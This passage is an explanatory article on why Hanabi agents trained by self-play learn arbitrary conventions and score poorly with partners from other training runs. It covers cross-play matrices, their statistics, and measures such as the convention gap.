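# Arbitrary conventions learned in self-play and why they fail with new partners

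## What are self-play, conventions and cross-play?

AI agents that learn a cooperative task by playing with copies of themselves often score close to the maximum together, but almost nothing with agents trained on the same task by the same method in a separate run. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from the card game Hanabi, where a perfect game earns 25 points. Under one of the training settings tested, four-player teams averaged 24.59 points when the agents had trained together and 0.31 when each agent came from a different run.

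The runs share the same rules, learning algorithm and goal, so any differences between them come from chance. Explaining the failure requires one term from philosophy and some from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error.

### Training with a copy of oneself

In these tasks, two or more agents act together, and each observes only part of the situation. All receive the same reward, so no agent can gain at another's expense. Researchers usually model such a task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The model specifies the possible states, what each agent observes and can do, how actions change the state, and what reward follows.

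An agent's policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action the agent could take next, given everything it has seen and done so far. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights. For two agents with policies π1 and π2, J(π1, π2) is their expected return, meaning the total reward the pair collects on average over the randomness in the task and in their own choices. Papers on Hanabi report this as the average score.

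Self-play training looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected return. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write the objective as

π* = arg max J(π1, π2),

where π is the joint policy, that is, π1 and π2 taken together. A single learning process controls both sides, and often a single network fills every seat. The word also covers testing: an agent's self-play score is its average score with the partner it trained with.

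The formula contains no term for any other partner. Suppose two joint policies, (π1, π2) and (ρ1, ρ2), both reach the maximum. They score equally in self-play, but the mixed pair's return J(π1, ρ2) can be as low as the task allows. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that must avoid a collision by swerving left or right. Each training run settles on one side at random. If a safe pass earns one point and a crash earns none, two robots from the same run always earn 1, while two from separate runs crash half the time and average 0.5.

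Self-play became known through chess, Go and poker, where this difficulty does not arise. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) points out that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the different equilibria (combinations of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own) are interchangeable. A player can follow one equilibrium against an opponent following another and lose nothing, which is not guaranteed in cooperative games.

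A training run is one complete training from one random starting point. The random seed is the number that sets the computer's random number generator, which in turn determines things like the network's initial weights, the shuffles of the deck and the exploratory moves. Researchers often call the run itself a "seed", so two seeds of a method are two runs that differ only by chance.

### Conventions

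The robots' choice of side is an example of what the philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), called a coordination problem. One of his examples is a winding two-lane road. Drivers care little whether they keep left or right, provided the others do the same, but a mixture puts everyone in danger. "Everyone left" and "everyone right" are both equilibria. Lewis called them coordination equilibria because no driver would be better off if any single driver, whether that driver or another, switched sides. He defined a coordination problem as a situation in which the agents' interests mostly coincide and at least two such equilibria exist, each strictly better for every agent than anything that agent could reach by departing from it alone.

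A convention is a regularity of behaviour that solves a recurring coordination problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises Lewis's view of it as an arbitrary and self-perpetuating solution. In the strict version of his definition, everyone conforms, everyone expects the others to conform, their preferences roughly agree, and everyone wants full conformity once nearly everyone conforms. The convention is arbitrary because there must also be an alternative regularity that people would want everyone to follow if nearly everyone followed it. Lewis also required all of this to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

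Trained agents fit the behavioural part of this definition better than the mental part. Once both robots swerve right, neither gains by changing, and it would have worked as well if both swerved left. But a network can behave this way without holding any beliefs about its partner's beliefs. Several philosophers doubt that people need such beliefs either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Ken Binmore and Richard Moore as critics of the common-knowledge condition, and describes Tyler Burge's case of an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge held that their language is still conventional, because whether it is arbitrary depends on the situation and not on what the speakers think about it. An agent that has only played with copies of itself is in much the same position as these speakers.

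*Convention for One Thought* (2026) treats Lewis's account as arguably still the received view, and argues that a single individual can have conventions too, in the form of arbitrary patterns that coordinate past and future selves. This is one reply to someone who might object that a network playing with itself is not a society.

In learned policies, a convention is a regularity that gives an action a meaning for partners and that could have been different without changing the payoff. The word is an observer's description of the agents' behaviour. Bard and colleagues note that their agents learn a policy without explicitly encoding any conventions.

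### Hanabi

Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card on the stacks. The maximum score is 25, though some shuffles make it impossible to reach. Each player holds five cards, or four in games with four or five players, and can see everyone's cards except their own.

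On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. A played card joins its colour's stack if it is the next card in that stack; otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives. The team starts with eight information tokens and uses one for each hint. Discarding a card or completing a stack returns one. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when everyone has had a final turn after the last card is drawn.

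Bard and colleagues count at most 29 hints in a game: the eight starting tokens, up to 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. The team wants to play 25 cards, each with both a colour and a rank to find out. Even though one hint can point at several cards, literal hints cannot cover all of that, so good teams give hints that convey more than their literal meaning.

Bard and colleagues give an example of a hint that conveys more than its literal meaning. In a four-player game, the yellow stack has reached 2 and the red stack has not begun. One player, Ana, holds a red 1, which would start the red stack, and a yellow 1, which is now useless. A teammate could point out her 1s, but Ana would not know which to play. The teammate instead tells her that one particular card is red. Taken literally, the hint gives only the card's colour. But it used a token, and Ana can see that the teammate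 could have pointed out another player's playable blue 1 instead. The teammate most likely chose her red card because she can play it now, so it must be the red 1. Because the teammate gave the colour rather than the rank, she may also infer that one of her other cards is a useless 1.

The rules fix only the literal part of that message. Another team could take a colour hint to mean "keep this card" and signal plays in some other way, and either code can work as long as both players use it. If the teammate means "play" but Ana understands "keep", the red 1 stays in her hand and the token is wasted. If the teammate means "keep" but Ana understands "play", she may lose a life and a card the team needs by playing it.

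Not every regularity in good play is arbitrary. Teams usually begin by hinting 1s because the rules let players put them down at once. Many cases lie in between. Ana's reading of the hint, for example, was a sensible guess even without prior agreement. Some of Lewis's successors therefore treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree. Experienced human players leave less to guesswork. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) collected more than 147,000 games from the site hanab.live, all of which follow the H-Group conventions, a shared collection of techniques that players learn and combine.

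Published Hanabi scores are not always comparable, because researchers differ on how to score a game that ends when the team loses its third life. Under the official rules, which Bard et al. and Dizdarević et al. follow, the team scores zero. Much of the earlier research let the team keep the points it had made. Hu et al. also do this because they think it is fairer to partners who have never met.

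The choice of scoring rule has little effect on the average score of partners who understand each other and seldom lose all their lives, but it has a large effect on that of strangers. When Hu and colleagues paired people with an agent trained by self-play, the pairs averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. The official rule scores those games as zero, so the average under it could not have exceeded 3.75, which is 15% of the maximum score of 25.

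### Cross-play

Cross-play means testing agents from different training runs together, with no further learning. A cross-play matrix lists the score for every pairing, with the self-play scores on the diagonal. The matrix below shows invented scores for three runs of one method in two-player Hanabi. Each row is the run that supplies the first player, and each column is the run that supplies the second.

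| Invented scores | Run A second | Run B second | Run C second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A first | 24 | 2 | 5 |
| Run B first | 4 | 23 | 0 |
| Run C first | 3 | 1 | 22 |

The entries for A with B (2) and B with A (4) differ because the two seats are not the same: the first player of run A may suit the second player of run B worse than the reverse. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, take the average of the two as the pair's cross-play score, which here is 3. For the method as a whole they compare two means:

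- mean self-play score (diagonal): (24 + 23 + 22) / 3 = 23
- mean cross-play score (off the diagonal): (2 + 5 + 4 + 0 + 3 + 1) / 6 = 2.5
- self-play/cross-play gap: 23 − 2.5 = 20.5

A gap near zero between self-play and cross-play scores means agents do as well with strangers as with their training partners. A large gap suggests they rely on conventions their new partners don't share. Interpreting the gap also requires the self-play score, since agents that never learned the game would show no gap either.

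The off-diagonal mean can hide large differences between pairs. Suppose runs A and B happened to learn the same convention and scored 23 together in both seatings, while C scored 0 with either. The mean would be 46 / 6, or about 7.7, which no pair scored. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores in Yokai, another cooperative game, tend to cluster around several values, so a handful of runs may miss some of the clusters.

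The entries are also not independent measurements. In a three-run matrix, each run takes part in four of the six off-diagonal entries, so one unusual run can change most of the table. Forkel and colleagues show that the usual mean is still correct on average but that the usual margin of error is not. They propose using each run in only one pairing, so that six runs yield three independent pairs. This takes a lot of computing time, since one of their runs took over 40 hours on a graphics processor for two-player Hanabi and over 100 for five players. They used the usual estimate for their main Hanabi results, with four or five runs per method.

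With more than two players, "cross-play" can mean different mixtures of agents. Bard and colleagues ran four-player tests in which one agent joined three copies of another. Forkel and colleagues filled each of the four seats with an agent from a different training run, so no two players had trained together.

Researchers use cross-play mainly to study zero-shot coordination, the problem of designing a training method whose independently trained agents cooperate when they first meet. Hu and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from several makers that have to deal with one another in unfamiliar traffic. The makers can agree on a training method in advance, but they cannot train their cars together. Running one program with different random seeds is an easy but imperfect substitute for having separate makers, who would each write their own code.

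Wolski and colleagues tested that substitute on Other-Play, a variant of self-play in which each partner sees the task under its own random relabelling, for instance with card colours swapped. They built 22 versions of the program for Yokai, trained eight seeds of each, and kept the 11 versions that played competently. Agents from the same version but different seeds averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. For this method and this game, changing the code as well as the seed lowered scores barely more than changing the seed alone.

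## How far do scores fall when separately trained Hanabi agents are paired?

In two-player Hanabi, agents that average 23 or 24 points with their training partners have averaged from 2 to 23 points with agents from other training runs, depending on the method and which runs were paired. With four or five players, averages were below half a point in the one study that filled every seat from a different run. The experiments differ in design and scoring, so their numbers do not show a trend over time.

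### The matrices of 2019 and 2020

Bard and colleagues tested two learning methods. ACHA (Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent) trains a network that both chooses an action and predicts the points still to come, so that training can reinforce choices that turned out better than predicted. Rainbow, known from Atari video games, estimates how many points each available action will lead to and takes the action with the highest estimate. The ACHA agents trained for 20 billion turns and the Rainbow agents for 100 million. *A Cooperative Benchmark*, the blog post that announced the study, equates the 20 billion turns with 166 million hours of human play at 30 seconds a move.

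For the two-player matrix, Bard and colleagues ran ACHA 50 times with identical settings. About a third of the runs got stuck below 15 points. They kept the ten best agents, added the best Rainbow agent, and had each of the eleven play 1,000 games with every other agent and with itself. One Rainbow agent was enough because separate Rainbow runs had learned nearly the same strategy.

All eleven agents scored 20 or more when paired with themselves. With other partners their scores dropped sharply, and some scored essentially zero with everyone else. According to the blog post, new two-player teams of ACHA agents averaged 2 or 3 points and lost their three lives almost immediately. The luck of the deal explains little of the drop, because the standard error of each matrix entry (the usual measure of how far chance may have moved an average) was below 0.09 points across 1,000 games. Generally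 poor play doesn't explain it either, because the matrix excludes the weak runs.

According to the same post, a simple hand-coded strategy that gives random hints averages 5.1 points, about twice the average for mixed teams of trained agents. A plausible reason is that trained agents interpret each hint as if it came from their usual partner. Even a random hint gives a true colour or rank, but an agent that misreads a hint can play a card that does not fit, and the third such mistake reduces the score to zero.

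The four-player matrix used the ten best ACHA agents from 30 runs, again with one Rainbow agent. Each team combined one agent with three copies of another. Bard and colleagues recommend this setup because a team of four different agents might fail when the other three clash with each other, even if the agent under test is not at fault. Scores again fell dramatically, so one unfamiliar agent is enough to disrupt a team whose other three players share the same conventions.

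ACHA agents also played with SmartBot, a hand-written program that deduces its own cards by assuming its partners are also SmartBots. SmartBot crashed in every game because the ACHA agents made moves that it assumes no player would make. Simple fixes stopped the crashes, but the teams then scored zero.

None of these agents could adapt to a new partner. Bard and colleagues propose that future tests let an agent first watch ten games its new teammates play among themselves, but ACHA and Rainbow cannot use such games. Their matrices therefore measure only whether two finished policies are already compatible.

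In 2020 Hu and colleagues produced a second matrix as a baseline for Other-Play. They trained twelve agents by ordinary self-play using the Simplified Action Decoder, which then held the best Hanabi scores among reinforcement learning methods. Every pair played 10,000 games. The agents averaged 23.97 points with themselves and 2.52 with each other. The researchers used the more lenient scoring, so the official rules could only have lowered the 2.52.

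They also report an average of 3.02 without the worst of the twelve agents. Excluding that agent removes 22 of the 132 off-diagonal entries but, judging from the two averages, almost none of the total points, so it averaged less than a tenth of a point with the other eleven.

The figure of 2.52 does not isolate the effect of the random seed, because most of the paired agents also differed in network design. The twelve agents came from four designs with three seeds each. The designs had one or two ordinary layers before the memory layers, and some had an extra connection that bypassed the memory layers. Hu and colleagues varied the design to give the agents different capacities. Only 24 of the 132 entries pair agents that differ in seed alone.

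For a test with human players in the same paper, Hu and colleagues downloaded self-play agents that the developers of SAD had released and picked the one with the best cross-play score. It averaged 23.99 in self-play and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed. Because it was the best of its group, its score overstates how well the group does in cross-play, and it may have come from a variant of SAD with an additional training task that makes agents more alike. Still, the result shows that two self-play runs of one program can produce largely compatible agents.

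### IPPO with two to five players

Forkel and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in 2025, in which each matrix used one network design and only the random seed varied. They used independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), a standard baseline in this field. It raises the probability of actions that brought more reward than expected and limits how much the policy can change in one update. "Independent" means that each agent learns only from its own observations, though in these experiments one network controlled every player.

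Training with IPPO usually includes a bonus for keeping action choices random, which stops an agent from settling too early on whatever worked first. The results below use a weight of 0.01 for this bonus, called the entropy coefficient, which is a common choice. Each run lasted 10 billion steps, after which Forkel and colleagues made each agent always take its most probable action. The last column gives the number of different groups of runs behind each cross-play average, counting groups that differ only in seating order as one.

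| Players | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Different groups of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 9.06 | 6 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 21.19 | 4 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.28 | 1 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.77 | 1 |

Self-play scores hardly change with the number of players. In cross-play, where separately trained agents play together, agents score 63% of their self-play score in two-player games but about 1% in games with four or five players.

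The two-player figure has since had one independent check. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) played 1,024 new games per pairing with four of the trained two-player agents. The average scores were 24.53 in self-play and 15.63 in cross-play, almost exactly the original values. They scored a game as zero when the team lost all three lives, so an average near zero means that nearly every game ended that way, though the team may well have placed some cards first.

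This check repeated the games without retraining the agents. Forkel and colleagues did train another four two-player agents for an appendix on a different training setting, where one row nominally has the same settings as the main table. Its cross-play average is 22.78, compared with 15.45 in the main table. The self-play averages, 24.18 and 24.51, also differ by more than their standard errors would suggest, so the two experiments may have differed in some details. Still, on the published settings, one batch of four runs lost 9 points in cross-play and another lost less than 2.

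*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) partially checks these results with more seeds. It reports on ten IPPO agents in two- and four-player games of a smaller Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. Their scores also fell drastically in cross-play, and varied more between pairs than between self-play teams. Because the game is smaller, these scores are hard to compare with those from full Hanabi.

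### Why larger teams may do worse

Nobody has isolated the reason for the steep fall between two and four players, so the explanations that follow are conjectures.

The simplest explanation is that a larger team of strangers contains more pairs that may be incompatible. Two players form one pair, three form three, four form six and five form ten. Suppose that any two runs are either fully compatible or not at all, that each pair is compatible with probability 0.63 (the two-player ratio in the table) independently of the others, and that a team scores only if all its pairs are compatible. The chance of a working team is then 0.63 for two players, 0.63³ or 0.25 for three, 0.63⁶ or 0.06 for four, and 0.63¹⁰ or 0.01 for five. Multiplying these probabilities by the self-play scores gives predictions of about 15, 6, 1.5 and 0.2 points, not far from what Forkel and colleagues measured.

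The match is weak evidence. Compatibility is not really independent from pair to pair, because if A understands B and B understands C, then A probably understands C. The starting value is also uncertain. With the appendix's ratio of 22.78 to 24.18, the same arithmetic predicts about 17 points for four players, but the measured score was 0.31. If that ratio is more accurate, something else must change as teams grow.

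One possible explanation is the number of available signals. A player can name any of five colours or five ranks to each teammate, which allows up to 10 different hints per teammate, or 40 with four teammates. Choosing which teammate to hint can also carry a message. More signals allow more possible codes, so two training runs can differ in more ways.

Larger teams can also pack more information into each hint, because everybody sees it and it can instruct all the teammates at once. Bard and colleagues describe a hand-written program, HatBot, that does this with modular arithmetic. It gives each possible instruction a number, adds up the numbers for all teammates, and uses the remainder to choose the hint. Each teammate can see everyone's cards except its own, so it can work out the others' instructions, subtract them and find its own. A player who doesn't know the code can't do this. WTFWThat,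 a program built on a similar idea, averages 19.45 points with two players and 24.89 with five. It is unclear whether IPPO agents learn anything similar, but the hand-written programs show that a team of five can gain much more from a private code than a pair can.

Hanabi's rules further lower the scores of larger mixed teams. A team has three lives whatever its size, so four separately trained agents are allowed no more mistakes than two. Larger teams can also give fewer hints over the whole game, because more cards remain in the players' hands at the end, so they rely more on hints that carry meaning beyond their literal content.

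Separately trained agents don't inevitably fail in larger teams. Forkel and colleagues nearly closed the gap between self-play and cross-play scores by changing one training setting, both for pairs and for teams of four.

### How far to trust a small matrix

Forkel and colleagues report a standard error of 1.89 for the two-player average of 15.45. It comes from the usual estimate, which treats the twelve off-diagonal entries as independent measurements although they share runs. A short calculation can show how wrong it may be.

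Take m runs, which form P = m(m − 1)/2 different pairs. Let σ be the standard deviation of the pair scores, that is, their typical distance from the mean, and let c be the correlation between the scores of two pairs that have a run in common. Each pair has a run in common with 2(m − 2) others. The standard error of the average is then

σ √[(1 + 2(m − 2)c) / P].

With four runs this becomes σ √[(1 + 4c)/6], whereas the usual method gives σ/√12. The correlation c ranges from 0, when a score depends entirely on the particular match between two runs, to 0.5, when each run adds its own fixed amount to the score of any team it joins. If seating order makes little difference, the usual standard error is too small by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.4, so the 1.89 should be between 2.7 and 4.6.

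With this correction, 15.45 and 22.78 no longer look contradictory. They differ by about 7 points, or 1.5 to 2.5 times the combined standard error, and chance could produce such a difference with only four runs on each side. The average loss for two-player IPPO at this setting could be anywhere from modest to severe.

Forkel and colleagues had only four training runs for the four-player game and five for the five-player game, so each game had only one possible group of agents, which they seated in every possible order. The reported standard errors of 0.02 and 0.01 therefore reflect how much the seating order mattered, and don't measure how much scores would vary with new training runs. One badly fitting agent could have ruined every four-player game in the sample. The three-player average of 3.57 is slightly better supported because it comes from four overlapping groups. Scores dropped by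 more than 20 points at all three team sizes, which is unlikely to be a fluke in every case, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

The averages also hide large differences between pairs. By the usual formula, a standard error of 1.89 over twelve entries implies that the two-player IPPO scores had a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, so some pairs must have scored well above 15 and others well below. For the twelve SAD agents, the same formula gives a standard deviation of about 3.9 around a mean of 2.52. Since no score can fall below zero, most of those pairs must have scored close to zero while a few did far better, which makes the mean a poor guide to how any one pair will do.

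Even a full matrix of scores doesn't show why a particular pair scores low. The two agents may attach different meanings to the same hint. An unfamiliar partner also leads an agent into situations that never came up in training, where it may play badly, as SmartBot did when its partners' moves contradicted its assumptions. Distinguishing these causes requires looking at what the agents do after particular hints.

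### Can seeds stand in for separate programs?

Chirra and colleagues consider good cross-play between seeds necessary but not sufficient for cooperation with strangers. If agents from separate runs of a method cannot cooperate with each other, they are unlikely to cooperate with anyone else's agents. But agents from runs of the same program might cooperate only because they share its quirks.

Wolski and colleagues designed their test of Other-Play in the game Yokai to catch this. They started from an IPPO program and changed the type of network, the entropy coefficient and details that published descriptions often leave out. These included how the initial weights are drawn, whether the learning rate shrinks during training, how many layers the network has and how strongly the agent discounts later rewards. The 22 implementations took 176 training runs in all.

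Wolski and colleagues set the threshold for competent play at an average of 5 points in self-play and discarded the half of their agents that missed it. This was reasonable because agents that cannot play would have lowered the scores without revealing anything about conventions. In cross-play, the remaining agents averaged 4.89 points within an implementation (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 between implementations (4.75 to 4.94). For comparison, Chirra and colleagues report a self-play score of 6.6 points for Other-Play in the nine-card version of Yokai.

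Wolski and colleagues also handled the statistics more carefully than most earlier studies did. Within each implementation, they used each seed in only one pairing, as Forkel and colleagues had proposed. This helped because three of the eight seeds in one implementation were noticeably weaker. If every seed had been paired with every other, these three would have been in 18 of the 28 pairs and could have made the whole implementation look like a poor partner.

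The result supports using seeds as a stand-in only in a narrow case. It covers one game, one learning algorithm and one method for producing compatible agents. Wolski and colleagues attribute these limits to training time, which was up to nine hours per seed. One team also made all 22 implementations by deliberately changing a program it understood. Separate companies might disagree about something more basic, such as which features of the task count as interchangeable.

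The test also does not cover ordinary self-play, the method that produced the low scores in Hanabi. Other-Play removes some of the arbitrary choices on which runs could differ, which may be why details of the code no longer matter much. They may matter more in ordinary self-play. The released SAD agent scored 20.99 points with partners of its own design, compared with an average of 2.52 in a matrix of mixed designs. This is consistent with code details mattering more, but no one has yet run the experiment that would separate the two effects.

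## What do the learned conventions look like?

Some learned conventions are simple. Bard and colleagues describe an ACHA agent whose colour hints meant that the partner could probably discard its fourth card. Another ACHA agent, trained in the same way, used different colours to indicate which card the partner should play. If the first agent names a colour to get a useless card discarded, the second may play a card instead and lose the team a life. The agents' rank hints also differed, marking cards in different positions as playable.

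### Tables of responses

A table of how an agent responds to each of its partner's possible moves shows these meanings. In a two-player game, an agent can discard or play any of its five cards, or hint any of five colours or five ranks, which makes 20 kinds of move. Each entry is a conditional probability, P(next action | partner's last action). It gives the share of times the agent followed a given partner move with a given move of its own.

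Bard and colleagues report that one ACHA agent most often responded to a colour hint by discarding its fourth card. It did this 37% to 45% of the time, depending on the colour, although that discard made up only about 10% of its moves overall. When its partner pointed out the agent's 1s, the agent played its fifth and newest card 64% of the time.

The replies to all five colours were nearly the same, so the code depended mainly on whether a hint named a colour or a rank. Swapping red and blue throughout the game would hardly change this code, but it would change what the hints mean for an agent that uses each colour for a different card.

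The tables were much more similar across Rainbow runs. In two of these tables, the agent played its newest card about half the time after a hint of 1, 2 or 3. Rainbow agents also hinted colours three to four times less often than ACHA agents, and Bard and colleagues found no sign that particular colours had specific meanings.

Hu and colleagues made similar tables for their SAD agents, which averaged 2.52 points in cross-play. They chose the agent with the best cross-play score and the partner it did worst with, and had each play 1,000 games with itself. One agent used a hint of the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while the other took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Because they deliberately chose a badly matched pair, the example shows how conventions can clash but not how often they do.

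The tables capture only the simplest part of a code. They average over every situation in which a hint was given and ignore which cards it pointed to. An entry of 40% could reflect a strict rule that applies in 40% of cases or a weak tendency that applies in all of them. A reply can also be common after a hint for reasons unrelated to the hint's meaning, such as when the hint uses the last information token and the next player has to play or discard.

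Codes that run over several moves are even harder to spot. Hu and colleagues found that one agent trained with Other-Play tended to use a colour hint either to tell its partner to save a card or to start a two-part message that a rank hint then completed. They worked this out partly by playing with the agent themselves.

### Does different behaviour predict low scores?

If clashing conventions cause the low scores, agents whose behavior differs more from each other's should score lower together. Two studies tested this by giving both agents in a pair the same game situations and counting how often they chose different moves.

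Jeon and Kim (2023), in *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation*, trained 11 Rainbow agents with the same settings. They sampled about 86,000 situations from 1,100 games and recorded each agent's preferred move in each. Across the 55 possible pairs, the correlation between behavioural difference and score was −0.978. This means that scores fell almost in a straight line as the difference grew.

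Much of this correlation may come from a single agent. Agent 7 averaged 19.58 points with itself but failed with all the others, and its choices differed from theirs far more than the others' choices differed among themselves. It appears in 10 of the 55 pairs, and two well-separated groups of points can produce a correlation close to −1 even if there is little relationship within either group. The correlation is therefore clear evidence that the most unusual agent was also a bad partner, but weaker evidence that the smaller differences among the other ten were related to how well they played together. Bard and colleagues found that Rainbow runs learn nearly the same strategy, but one of the 11 runs here did not.

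Jeon and Kim also paired the Rainbow agents with six hand-written programs. Every pair averaged less than 8 points, and the correlation weakened to −0.554. They attribute the weaker correlation to the narrow range of scores, which left little variation to explain.

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, used a larger and more varied sample. Suppose an agent with policy π trained with a partner π_p and now meets a new partner π_o. Their measure is the probability that the old partner would have made the same move as the new one:

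S = E[1 if π_o(τ) = π_p(τ), otherwise 0].

Here τ is what the new partner has seen and done so far, and E is the average over situations that arise when the agent and its new partner play together. In these experiments, one network controlled both players during training, so the old partner was a copy of the agent.

Yu and colleagues trained ten agents with each of three methods, SAD and the simpler independent Q-learning (IQL) and value decomposition networks (VDN). They ran 10,000 games for each of the 900 ordered pairs of the 30 agents. The correlation between similarity and score was 0.874 for pairs with an IQL agent, 0.905 for pairs with a SAD agent, and between those values for pairs with a VDN agent.

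These figures are probably somewhat too high for agents that have not trained together. The 900 combinations include each agent paired with itself, where similarity is exactly 1 and the score is usually high. They also share agents, so they are not 900 independent tests. Still, scores rose with similarity for all three methods, which a single odd agent could not easily explain.

Both measures count every disagreement equally. Two agents may choose different cards when either is safe to play, and lose nothing. They may also agree on nearly every move but disagree about one hint that comes up in every game, and lose a life each time. The correlations therefore support the idea that disagreements lower scores, but they don't show which disagreements matter.

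Yu and colleagues also tried to make agents less dependent on an exact match with their partners. For the last 100 of 500 training epochs, they replaced the partner's chosen move with a random one 20% of the time. The average cross-play score between agents trained with the same method rose from 7.70 to 11.38 for VDN and from 13.55 to 15.72 for IQL. For SAD it rose only from 14.12 to 14.70, which is within the margin of error. So how much an agent's score drops with a different partner also depends on how well the agent copes with unexpected moves.

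### The convention gap

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) tries to measure how much meaning a hint carries by comparing how often a player's cards would be expected to fail, given only the literal information, with how often they do fail. A low score or a difference in behaviour does not show how much meaning a hint carries.

When a player is about to play a card, the literal information consists of what every hint has ruled in or out and which cards the player can see elsewhere. From this one can list every hand the player might hold and calculate the exact probability that the chosen card won't fit on its stack. Call this probability p̂, and let y be 1 if the card fails and 0 if it succeeds. Over N plays, the convention gap is

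gap = (p̂₁ + … + p̂_N)/N − (y₁ + … + y_N)/N,

or the mean literal failure probability minus the actual failure rate. It is given in percentage points.

Fukushima and colleagues work through an example. Hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue and to a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. The player can also see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 in the partner's hand or the discard pile. There are no hints about the player's other cards. That leaves eight copies that the card could be:

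| Possible card | Unseen copies | Can be played now? |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Five of the eight copies would fail, so p̂ is 5/8, or 62.5%. If a team made many plays like this and only 10% failed, the gap between its predicted and actual failure rates would be 52.5 points. The players would have been getting information beyond the literal content of the hints.

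Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap must approach zero over many games if three conditions hold:

- The deck is shuffled fairly.
- The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the literal response they produce. A partner who picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour or rank meets this condition.
- The player acts only on the record of the game, with no outside information such as a gesture or a glimpse of the deck.

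Under these conditions, the partner's choice of hint gives no information beyond the hint's literal meaning. Every shuffle that fits the record remains equally likely, so the literal probability is also the true one. A simulation of about 2 million such plays gave a gap of −0.01 points.

A gap that persists over many games therefore means that at least one condition fails. With a fair deck and no outside information, it must be the second condition, which means the partner's choices carried extra information. But this does not prove that the players share a convention. The partner might prefer to point out playable cards, as many beginners do, and the player might play whatever is pointed out. In simulations with partners that hinted playable cards, simple rule-based players produced gaps of 1.15 to 15.50 points.

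A gap of zero does not rule out a convention either. A player who only plays cards that are certain to fit has a gap of zero, whatever the partner's hints mean. Positive and negative gaps in different situations can also cancel out. Because the measure covers only plays, it would also miss much of a convention like the ACHA agent's signal to discard the fourth card.

### What the gap shows in trained agents and people

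Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to agents trained by off-belief learning. These agents interpret past moves as if a fixed policy had made them, but expect future moves to follow the policy they are learning. At level 1, the fixed policy moves at random, so hints mean little beyond their literal content. Each higher level uses the policy from the level below as its fixed policy, so hints can carry more meaning.

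The table compares these agents with human pairs, people playing with AI partners, and pairs of hand-written programs. All games had two players.

| Players | Literal failure probability | Actual failure rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-belief level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| Off-belief level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| Off-belief level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
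| Off-belief level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Pairs of hand-written programs | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

At level 5, the agents chose cards that looked three times as risky, based on the literal information alone, as those they chose at level 1, but they failed less than half as often. The hand-written programs' near-zero result is mostly due to caution, since 82% of their plays were certain to succeed.

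The human pairs had a larger gap than Level 5 but averaged fewer points per game (18.5 against 24.16), so a larger gap does not mean better play. The human games came from hanab.live, the home of the H-Group conventions, so they are not typical of casual play.

#### One rule explains most of level 5's gap

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) breaks the gap down by situation. At level 5, 40.4% of all plays came immediately after the partner gave a colour hint that pointed to the card played. A colour hint gives no direct information about rank. Based on the literal information alone, 41.1% of these plays should have failed, but only 0.8% did. This situation accounts for 75.1% of level 5's gap.

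The rule behind it seems to be that a colour hint marks a card as playable. Level 1 hardly uses this rule, with a gap of 1.0 point in the same situation. The human pairs' gap there was 40.9 points, almost the same as level 5's 40.3.

Such a rule can fail when level 5 plays with level 1, which also gives colour hints, but not reliably for cards that can be played at once. When level 5 played a card straight after one of these hints, the play failed 13.3% of the time. The pair averaged 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that level 1 scored with a copy of itself. The problem is that level 5 treats the hints as a signal to play when level 1 does not use them that way, not that the two agents have competing codes.

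#### A human convention that no level learns

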